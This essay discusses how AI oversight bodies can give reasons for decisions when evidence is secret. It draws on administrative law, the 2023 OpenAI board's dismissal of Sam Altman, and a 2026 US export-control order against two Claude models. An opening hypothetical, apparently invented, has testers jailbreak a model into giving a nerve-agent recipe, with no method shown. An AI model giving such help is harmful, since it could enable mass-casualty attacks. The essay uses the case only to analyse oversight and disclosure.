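# Giving reasons for high-stakes AI safety decisions when the evidence is secret

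## What a duty to give reasons is, and why secrecy strains it

A duty to give reasons requires people who hold power over others to explain their decisions. It is narrower than a duty to publish, since a judge can explain a verdict without releasing the whole case file. Courts in most democracies have this duty, as do many government agencies when they turn down an application or write a regulation, but company boards mostly do not.

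The duty matters for artificial intelligence because several kinds of body can now stop an AI system or remove the head of the company that makes it. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and US officials took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline in June 2026. Here, an oversight body is any board, regulator, ministry, court or outside reviewer that can stop an AI system, remove a leader, or judge whether either should happen. The addressee is the company or person the decision binds or removes.

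Suppose a government reviewer is testing a company's new model and finds a series of innocent-looking questions that gets it to produce a working recipe for a nerve agent. The reviewer orders the company to switch the model off that afternoon. Customers lose their service, the company loses money, and people want to know why. Describing the questions would let anyone with access to a rival model that has the same weakness use them to get the recipe. But if the reviewer says only that the model was unsafe, nobody who hasn't seen the evidence can tell whether the order was sound, mistaken, or a favour to a competitor.

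An explanation has four parts. The decision is to switch this model off today. The standard behind it might be that no model may give a novice serious help towards a chemical weapon. The reason connects the two: testers with no chemistry training got such help from this model, and the company's filters failed to stop them. The evidence is the transcripts, which include the testers' questions. In this case only the evidence is dangerous, so the reviewer can publish the rest.

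Officials can disclose or withhold each part separately. A ministry could publish its standard but keep a decision secret by privately asking a company to withdraw a model. A regulator could block a model whose test scores are already public without saying which score was the reason. Or it could explain that it blocked the model for scoring too high on a biology test without disclosing the threshold.

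Hiding the standard is especially damaging. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, sets out the case against secret law: people cannot judge rules they have never seen or adjust their conduct to them, and the other branches of government cannot check the branch that wrote them. The brief also gives the counterargument that people who know the rules of surveillance may find it easier to evade. For a halted model, this counterargument has some force if the standard is a precise test that a developer could train a model to pass, but very little if the standard is a general one about harm.

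European Union law makes part of the same distinction. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to see their own file and requires officials to give reasons. The exception for confidentiality and business secrets applies only to the right to see the file. Jerry Mashaw (2007) quotes the article at the start of *Reasoned Administration*, his comparison of American and European law.

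### Who hears the reasons

Mashaw, a Yale law professor, adopts the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that people give reasons to manage relationships, and that the relationship determines which reasons are acceptable. An official explains upwards to superiors, legislators and courts, who can punish a bad answer. She explains sideways to other agencies, whose help she needs, and downwards to the public and to the particular people her order binds. The head of her bureau may accept "My supervisor told me to" as a reason, but a parliamentary committee is unlikely to.

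For the halted model, the audiences that matter most are the addressee (the company), a court, the legislature and the public. The reviewer can give the company's security team the exact questions, since the company already has the model and must repair it. A judge and a few members of a legislative committee can read the transcripts in a locked room. Only the public cannot see the questions, and that may be temporary, because describing the fault becomes less dangerous once the company and its rivals have fixed it.

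An order can also be legitimate in three senses, and it often has one kind of legitimacy without another. Legal legitimacy means that the order is lawful, normative legitimacy that it deserves acceptance, and perceived legitimacy that people accept it. The public may not believe a reviewer who acts lawfully and on good evidence, and an order can be popular but illegal. A reviewer's private explanation to a judge can settle whether the order is lawful without changing what the public believes.

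### What reasons are for

Lawyers mostly defend the duty to give reasons by pointing to its benefits. Ashley Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a study of the justifications that US officials write in classified settings, gathers the main arguments. Martin Shapiro, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that officials who must give reasons will weigh the pros and cons more carefully than those who can rule by fiat. He also pointed out that reasons leave a record, and that once a judge has one, "anything is possible". Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, added in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that writing reasons takes time, which slows down hasty deciders, and that officials cannot hide a bad motive when it is the only plausible explanation for the result. Mendes, a scholar of EU law, finds a similar discipline at the origins of European integration, where officials had to tie their acts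 to purposes that the treaty assigned them. On this account, the duty guides officials while they are deciding, before any judge gets involved.

Until recently, there was little observational evidence for these claims. In *Evidence from a Natural Experiment on the Effect of Public Reasoning Requirements*, Edward Stiglitz (2025) studied a US federal purchasing rule that required officials to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition. The rule applied only above a set contract value, so he could compare how behaviour changed above and below it. The requirement substantially raised the probability that officials put a contract out to competition, which was the statute's purpose. This is good evidence that having to explain decisions changes what officials do, but it comes from routine purchasing, which is quite different from an emergency order to switch off a model.

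Reasons also let people challenge decisions made about them. In 1987 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Belgian football trainer whose diploma the French authorities had refused to recognise. Mashaw quotes the court's ruling that where a fundamental right is at stake, people must be told the reasons for a refusal so that they can decide, knowing the facts, whether there is any point in going to court.

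Mashaw accepts all these uses but thinks they miss the main point. He argues that officials who coerce people without giving reasons treat them as objects of power and deny that they are citizens who can think for themselves. He would therefore have officials give reasons even when no court will review the decision. Kochan (2026) finds the same idea in the American Declaration of Independence, whose signers saw stating their reasons as a duty of respect and something they had to do before acting, as well as a way to persuade people.

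If the value of reasons lies in their uses, a sufficiently sharp and independent reader could secure most of that value by reviewing them in secret. But if Mashaw is right, telling a judge in secret can't replace telling the company, because the company is the one the order coerces.

His second argument applies especially to expert bodies. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he says that bureaucrats claim obedience because of what they know, and that their explanations are the only evidence that they have used that knowledge. The reviewer who halted the model was not elected, and claims authority on the basis of having understood the model when others did not. An order without reasons gives those others no way to judge that claim.

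The last function is consistency. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), Schauer observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he brought an umbrella because rain was forecast implies that he will bring one on other days with the same forecast. Similarly, a reviewer who says that a model was shut down because it gave novices a nerve-agent recipe has taken a position on every other model that does so, including those from companies the reviewer likes. Schauer likens this commitment to a promise. Other considerations can outweigh it, but the decider must then explain why they do.

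Deciders often prefer to say little because a broad reason commits them in future cases whose facts they cannot foresee. This is a serious drawback for someone regulating a technology that changes every few months. Schauer does not treat silence as a sign of laziness. The US Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without explanation, and juries do not explain their verdicts. Secrecy makes it much easier for an official to give a broad reason and later abandon it. In 1948 the Supreme Court struck down racially restrictive property covenants with a reason so broad that the Court later proved unwilling to follow it. Lawyers could point out the inconsistency because the Court had published the reason.

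### What American courts require of agencies

American courts have turned the demand for honest reasons into working rules for federal agencies. The central case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, decided in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had stopped the managers of a holding company from benefiting fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission said that court-made principles of fairness required this, but the Court found that they did not. The Commission might have been able to defend its order from its own experience of the industry, but it had made no such findings at the time, and the Court would not let it rely on findings it might have made. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) wrote in the Court's opinion that an agency's reasons did not need to be polished or take a particular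 form, but that courts would uphold an order only if the grounds on which the agency had acted could support it.

The rule applies only to agencies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons.

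After-the-fact reasons, which lawyers call "post hoc rationalizations", are grounds that officials offer later but did not rely on when they decided. The Court considered such reasons again in 1971, in a case about a highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had written no explanation when he approved the route, and he submitted sworn statements only after the lawsuit began. According to Mashaw, the Court refused to decide the case on those statements and sent it back, warning that the Secretary and his officials might have to testify about their reasoning. Officials can reduce the risk of having to testify by recording their reasons when they decide.

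The rule in *Chenery* is modest, as the later history of the case shows. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in 1947 that the Commission had reconsidered the case, reworked its reasoning and reached the same result. This time the Court upheld the order. An agency may therefore find better reasons for a decision, as long as it decides again based on those reasons.

In *State Farm* (1983) the Court asked for more. The federal road-safety agency had scrapped a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court said agencies must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made. This agency had never discussed amending the rule instead of dropping it, and had "submitted no reasons at all" for rejecting that option. By the same standard, a reviewer who wrote only "unsafe" would fail. A reviewer who proved the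 danger might also fail if they never explained why the company had to switch off the whole model, when blocking chemistry questions might have been enough.

Neither case depends on the public reading the officials' reasons. The judge has to see what officials wrote at the time, and a secret, dated memorandum would be enough if the judge could read it. A harder problem is pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one. Mashaw notes that once officials have produced reasons written at the time, courts will not examine the officials' motives without some special showing of corruption or bad faith. A false reason can therefore survive review if it was written promptly and argued well, and secrecy leaves fewer people who could notice that it is false.

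### The argument for publicity, and Thompson's reply

An older line of thought treats the need for secrecy as a warning sign. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that a principle of action is unjust if people cannot announce it without defeating their own purpose or provoking everyone against them. Because this test is hypothetical and applies only to the principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity concludes that neither the action nor the actual motive has to survive disclosure. A principle that passes the test may still be unjust for another reason.

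The reviewer's principle passes the test easily, because a government could publish a policy of switching off models that provide nerve-agent recipes and keeping the recipes secret. It could not publish a policy of switching off models whose makers have annoyed the minister and falsely citing safety as the reason. But officials who only imagine publicity are judging themselves, and the philosopher David Luban has argued for making real publicity more likely.

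In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens need publicity to hold officials to account, but that some policies they want would fail if officials carried them out in public. His solution is to let officials keep a policy or decision secret if they have justified the secrecy itself in an open process. Police forces, for example, can publicly defend using unmarked cars without revealing which cars they are. A legislature could likewise debate and pass a rule that lets reviewers withhold methods of misuse for a year, provided they show the methods to a judge.

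*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, a later essay that revisits Thompson, starts from the idea that political authority binds people regardless of what it commands, and asks whether a democracy can exercise such authority in secret. Even if it can, this means only that the company must obey the reviewer, and the company may still want to know whether the reviewer was right. Thompson's answer has a similar gap. An open debate can establish that some secrets are acceptable, but it cannot show that this halt was one of the cases the legislature had in mind. Someone other than the reviewer has to examine the evidence to confirm that.

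### Reasons for a small cleared audience

Deeks studies what such readers can achieve. She compares giving secret reasons with giving none at all, and accepts that public reasons are almost always better. She shows that American officials write many justifications, including for covert operations, that never leave the executive branch. Superiors, subordinates, lawyers from other agencies and sometimes allied governments read them. Officials also write for possible future readers, because secrets leak and later administrations open the files. One former CIA lawyer described a "Washington Post test", which meant asking how the American public would react if the information came out.

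Few of these readers can overturn a decision, but they can delay carrying it out or think less of the official who made it. Deeks argues that this is enough to make officials gather facts, answer objections and stick to their earlier positions. If a general gives secret reasons for releasing one detainee, people in several departments will expect the next similar detainee to be released too, and will want an explanation if he is not.

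Some of the failures she reports are serious. Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods, and other officials relied on them for several years. The reasons were written down, but the cleared readers did not provide the check that the public might have. Other secret reasons are barely stated, and an official who classifies a document may justify it with little more than a paragraph number. Government lawyers have also agreed that an operation was lawful without agreeing on why.

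A psychological finding that Deeks cites in passing may explain part of the pattern. Philip Tetlock reported that people who must answer to an audience whose views they do not know criticise their own reasoning in advance, while people who know what their audience thinks shift their reasons towards it. If that also applies to secret reasons, a few colleagues from the same office are a poor audience, and a security-cleared outsider with no known leaning is a much better one. The argument for secret reasons is therefore strongest where the reader is independent and can do something about a bad answer, and weak where the only readers are the reviewer's own staff.

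Secret reasons have two further limits, whoever reads them. First, assurances that officials argue carefully in private may give the public false comfort, as Deeks concedes. Outsiders cannot test these assurances, and some of the direct testimony that the process works comes from people who served in it. Second, the people affected by a secret decision almost never see the reasons for it. A company that isn't told the reasons cannot point out that the testers used the wrong version of its model. It would need at least a gist, a summary of the secret case that omits the sources and sensitive detail but is full enough for the company to answer.

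### Four grounds for silence

The case for withholding information depends on the kind of secret. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, like the questions in the invented case. Because the content itself is dangerous, whoever holds it, the hazard can justify keeping the method from the public, and sometimes also hints that would narrow the search for it. It rarely justifies hiding that a halt took place or what standard the reviewer applied, and it is a poor excuse for telling the company nothing. But sometimes the mere knowledge that a method exists is dangerous, because people learn that it is worth looking for, and then even a one-line reason does some harm.

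Classification is a legal status that officials give to information on grounds of national security. It restricts who may read the reasons for a decision, but officials still need to have reasons. Under the US order that Deeks describes, officials may not classify documents to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment, and most records lose their protection after twenty-five years. Officials can also explain why information is secret without revealing it. A 2009 Justice Department policy requires an agency that wants to withhold state secrets from a court to explain in detail what kind of information it is protecting, what harm disclosure would do, and why that harm is likely. Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust, because the policy does not require the agency to explain itself to anyone outside the executive branch.

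Confidential commercial information is business information, including trade secrets, that a regulator holds and may not publish. It often belongs to the company the decision is addressed to, so confidentiality is an odd reason to withhold it from that company. The company can also usually agree to disclosure if it wants the public to know the full story. The regulator has good reason to keep design details and customer lists from competitors, but much less reason to withhold its own conclusion that a product is dangerous, even if disclosing it would hurt sales.

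Disclosing reasons to the public is usually riskier than disclosing them to the company a decision concerns, but the reverse is true when the secret is a source's identity. If an employee has reported that her company faked its safety tests, the public could read the details without guessing who she was, while her managers might identify her immediately. The oversight body can fairly withhold her name and any fact that only a few people knew, and it can usually still tell the company what the accusation is. If even the accusation would identify her, the body must either find independent evidence or act without explaining itself to the company and let an outsider question her in private. This questioning also protects the company, because an official who wants a pretext can invent an informant.

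## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and published two sentences explaining why. Executives and staff repeatedly asked what he had done, but the directors would not give an example. By late Tuesday 21 November, the board had agreed to take him back. Much of the answer has since come out through a law firm's review, interviews, a journalist's book and a trial in 2026, so outsiders can now compare what the directors said with what they knew.

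### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still governed everything it did, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. In announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the board's job as advancing the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The board's independent directors held no shares. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but that neither it nor any other major investor had power at board level, and that the directors did not have to consult them.

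The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the board's chairman and the company's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Those four made a majority and could remove Altman without anyone else's approval, but they needed the company's roughly 770 employees to keep it running.

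### Five days in November

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), an account of evidence from the later trial. They told Altman on a video call at noon the next day. Sutskever broke the news and offered no explanation, according to *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article based on interviews with more than a dozen insiders. Altman, however, testified in 2026 that the board claimed he had been less than forthcoming and said little else (Quartz, 2026). At 12:19 the directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that day.

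The public statement said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. It added that the board no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave readers the decision, a standard (a chief executive must be honest with the people who oversee him) and a very general reason, but no supporting facts. OpenAI declined to tell the Associated Press what the lack of candour was about (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*).

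That afternoon Sutskever met with the staff alongside Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive. Employees asked dozens of questions, many of them versions of "what did Sam do?" Sutskever answered "No" when one asked whether they would ever find out.

The executives then demanded a call with the rest of the board and spent about 40 minutes pressing for examples. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. The executives warned them that regulators and the US attorney's office in Manhattan were already asking about the alleged lack of candour, so the truth would come out anyway. The directors spent a few hours with their lawyer and came back, still without specifics. People familiar with the executives told the Journal that the board said Altman often got his way and had been so deft that the directors couldn't give a specific example. The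 executives asked for written examples.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent the staff a memo that attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out "malfeasance" and any cause related to the company's finances, business, safety or security, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*. Lightcap belonged to the executive team that had failed to get an explanation the night before, and by Sunday he was negotiating for Altman's return. By rejecting the serious explanations people had thought of, his memo made it seem that the directors had fired the head of a company that investors were about to value at nearly $90 billion for a trivial reason.

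Altman spent Sunday in OpenAI's offices while he and the executives bargained with the board. That night the directors appointed a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also told staff, in their fullest explanation so far, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They called the decision a governance issue that had nothing to do with product safety, the pace of development or money, but still gave no example of the behavior. Fewer than a dozen people came to Shear's first staff meeting.

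Overnight, employees wrote an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had offered the two men a new AI unit. By the end of Monday, more than 700 people had signed, with Murati's name first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The signatories criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and complained that the directors had never produced written evidence, despite many requests.

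Altman also wanted the board to issue a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but the directors refused, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). At one point he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, but the board worried that people would think this incident was the only reason for his removal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board made up of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Toner and McCauley resigned.

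### What came out afterwards

The first official account came from the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board. Fortune (2024) reported that its lawyers examined 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. In March 2024, the board announced its unanimous conclusion that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and not to concerns about product safety, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

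The review settled, as far as a private review can, whether the dismissal was lawful. But its public summary described no incidents, so the public learned almost nothing about why trust had broken down. The people who read the full findings also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that her greatest concern about the episode was that the firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had called her as a witness and his lawyers represented her, but anyone can check her complaint against the summary.

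Two months after the review, Toner described specific incidents in a podcast interview. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of years of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic.

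Keach Hagey, one of the Journal reporters, gave more details in a 2025 article and in her book *The Optimist*. By her account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, and Toner discovered that it had approved only one. By the same account, he also told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, which McCauley had not said. When Bloomberg reported the dispute over Toner in 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

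The most detailed evidence was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors before the dismissal. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Her recorded testimony, played to the jury in Musk's case in May 2026, supported part of the memo, including her concern that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley testified about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's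 turn towards profit, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right about Altman.

An American court reviewing an agency would ask whether these reasons were devised after the fact. They mostly were not, since Sutskever's memo predates the dismissal and the board's Sunday message made the same complaint in general terms. Toner also told the jury in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. The denials about safety are consistent with these reasons too, but only barely. The directors thought that Altman had misled them about, among other things, how the company checked whether its products were dangerous, though they did not think that a product was dangerous. Staff who read "not about safety" could not have known this.

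The memo had a serious weakness, though. Sutskever passed on a claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever knew of no follow-up. He testified that he had believed Murati and has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Defenders of a duty to give reasons predict this kind of failure, because if the directors had expected to show the executives written examples on Friday afternoon, they would have had to check the examples first.

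### Why the directors kept quiet

The directors have given three reasons for their silence, and each covers a different part of it.

The directors wanted to protect their sources. Bloomberg reported that staff had approached board members warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Murati was the most important source. Manton (2025) quotes Hagey's book as saying that the directors felt they couldn't reveal that some of their most detailed evidence came from her. They had been relying on her to calm the employees, but by the weekend she was leading the revolt. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. The directors had relied on a confidential witness for their case and then made her the company's spokesperson. She was the person best placed to vouch for their decision, but she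 also had the most to lose by doing so.

Protecting Murati was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but it doesn't explain why the board withheld everything else. Directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch on their own, Toner had found the missing safety approvals, and McCauley knew what she had and hadn't said about Toner. The board could have given the executives those three examples on Friday without exposing a source outside the board. Murati's identity may also have been less secret than the directors assumed, since she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022 and apparently shared it with him.

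The second reason was fear of Altman. Toner said in 2024 that the directors believed he would fight them if he got any hint of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". This was a reason for secrecy before the vote, but once Altman had lost his job and his computer access, he knew everything the secrecy was meant to hide from him except the grounds for his removal.

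The directors also cited legal advice. Witnesses at the 2026 trial accused the board of following bad advice, but governance experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The directors have not said what the legal risk was. One obvious possibility is a defamation suit, because an employer who accuses someone of lying on a particular occasion may have to prove it. For that reason, lawyers often tell employers to say as little as possible. This is sensible when a company expects a lawsuit, but it is poor advice if the company could lose all its employees within days.

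Secrecy aside, the case against Altman was hard to summarise because it was cumulative. Toner said that Altman could always produce an innocuous explanation for any single event. Each example, released alone, would have looked too small to justify the dismissal, and the board had the same worry about his offer to apologise for one incident. The board could still have described the pattern specifically, since four dated examples and a sentence on why they mattered together would have fitted on a page.

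### Would an explanation have saved the decision?

One reading of these events is that the directors lost their authority because they would not explain themselves. Murati said much the same in her deposition, describing a process that people could not trust and a board that "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam". According to Toner, Murati had been unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board did something to legitimise its decision. The order of events also fits this reading, since the executives asked for reasons on Friday, asked again in writing, and then, over the weekend, began trying to force the directors out. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the board may have made the right decision and then undermined its own goals by carrying it out badly.

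The two people who knew the most both changed sides, which counts against this reading. Sutskever had written the 52 pages, and Murati had supplied most of the evidence in them. In the early hours of Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. In the same exchange, she said she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". Neither of them lacked an explanation. They seem to have concluded that the company would collapse without Altman, whatever he had done, and by then they were probably right. An explanation on Friday might have stopped the revolt from reaching that point, but the one Murati received on Sunday night, as the board replaced her, came too late.

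The other reading is that financial pressure would have reversed the board's decision however well the board explained it. The investment deal that valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion, which would have let employees sell shares, went on hold. Microsoft's job offer let staff threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Investors had no vote on the board, but they could influence people the board needed. Toner and McCauley took this view in 2024, when they wrote in the Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The view is also more comfortable for them as former directors, because it makes their silence less important.

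The evidence that employees signed the letter to protect their financial stakes is mostly circumstantial. Nobody has published a survey of why they signed. Sutskever, who had a large stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty or fear of being the one name missing from a public list. Toner's explanation is that they saw only two options, Altman's return or the end of the company. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Axios that they had prepared for a campaign from outside but had not expected near-unanimity among staff.

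Both readings are partly right. Staff and investors had a strong financial motive to want Altman back, and nothing the board said could have removed it. But the directors gave employees no reason to think that Altman had done anything serious, so those who felt uneasy about signing the letter had nothing to weigh against that motive. If the board had given specific reasons, fewer employees would probably have signed, and the executives would probably have been divided. It is much less certain that this would have kept Altman out. A private explanation to about a dozen executives on the Friday would have had the best chance, and it would not have required the board to publish anything.

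The 2026 trial was a weak test of the same question, because by then the old board had been gone for more than two years and KTVU put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. Witnesses finally gave the reasons in public and under oath, and Altman kept his job.

### What a listed company would have had to file

The board's silence broke no disclosure rule, because a private American company does not have to tell the public that it has replaced its chief executive, or why. Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange, by contrast, must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and the SEC publishes the form.

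Item 5.02 of the form covers departures and treats officers and directors differently. When a chief executive leaves, the company must report the departure and its date, but not whether the executive left voluntarily or what he or she did. The rule is stricter when a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or when a director is removed for cause. The company must then briefly describe the disagreement that it believes led to the departure, and file any letter the director has written about it. It must also show the director its account by the day it files, and let the director reply in a letter saying whether the account is right. The company must file that reply within two business days of receiving it.

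Item 4.01 applies a similar rule to auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. The worry is that managers will dismiss an auditor who has found something wrong. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose any significant disagreements they had over accounting or auditing during the last two financial years or since, even if they resolved them. It must also ask the auditor to write a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's disclosure, and file that letter.

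If OpenAI had been a listed company in November 2023 and its board had had the same powers, the company would have filed only Altman's name and a date for his removal as chief executive. (The comparison has to assume the same powers because only shareholders can remove a director of an ordinary Delaware company.) But Altman was also a director. If the board had removed him from that seat for cause, it would have had to describe the disagreement, and he could have answered in public. If it had called the removal "without cause", the filing could have given only the fact and the date. The board could therefore have avoided giving reasons, but it would have struggled to reconcile "without cause" with a press release accusing him of a lack of candour.

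The board also voted Brockman off, but its announcement said that he would be "stepping down as chairman" and staying on as president. He resigned within hours. A listed company would have had to report both his removal as a director and his resignation as president. It would also have had to word its statements carefully, because companies are liable under securities law for materially misleading statements even when they had no duty to speak.

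The largest difference would have come when Toner and McCauley left the board. If they resigned because they disagreed with how the company would now be run, the new board would have had to disclose that and file any reply the two wrote. They could have put their side on the public record within days, and Toner would not have needed to wait until May 2024. The same rule would have applied if Altman's October attempt to push Toner out over her paper had succeeded.

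The form would have come too late to help the board. Counting from the Friday and skipping Thanksgiving, it would have been due on 24 November, three days after the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Stock exchanges also expect companies to announce important news promptly, but OpenAI had done that with its press release. The SEC's rule would have added a short account of the dispute and a right of reply for the person who lost, without requiring anyone to publish evidence or name a source. The directors could have offered the account and the right of reply voluntarily.

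OpenAI may come under these rules yet. It was planning to sell shares to the public when Musk's case went to trial, PBS reported.

### The bodies that hold these powers now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the change subject to conditions. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

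The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the corporation's. But he can attend the corporation's board meetings and must receive the same safety information as its directors. The attorney general of Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

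Under these terms the committee must be told a good deal, so it is better placed than the 2023 board to find out what is happening inside the company. It is about as free as that board was to keep the information to itself. The conditions that the attorneys general announced do not require it to publish a decision to halt a model, or to give its reasons to the public or the company's staff. The company would learn of a halt because it would have to carry it out, and an attorney general could ask questions afterwards, using the ordinary powers of a charity supervisor.

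Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power than OpenAI's board had. Anthropic described it in 2023 as a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, rising over time to a majority of the board. The trustees cannot switch off a model or dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can choose directors who would. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This gives Anthropic's investors a formal way to override the Trust, whereas OpenAI's investors used pressure to get the board's decision reversed.

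At Anthropic too, the disclosure duties are mostly owed to the overseers. The company must notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly alter it. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy required executives who decided to deploy a model after testing it for dangerous capabilities to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Trust before deployment. The 2023 description does not require the trustees to explain their actions to the public, the staff or a director they remove. A stock-market listing would change this only slightly. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K would cover a director whom the trustees or the Foundation removed for cause, but no item on the form deals specifically with a decision to halt an AI model.

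## The US order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two Claude models offline with a letter. Anthropic's own trustees have no power to switch off a model. The department acted under export-control law, which Congress has exempted from most of the rules that require US agencies to explain their decisions. It published neither the letter nor its reasons, so for days Anthropic was the main public source on why the government had acted.

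### From release to restoration

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic warned the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with guardrails meant to restrict the most dangerous of those skills.

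Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the non-profit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit seeking the government's AI rules. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

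On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

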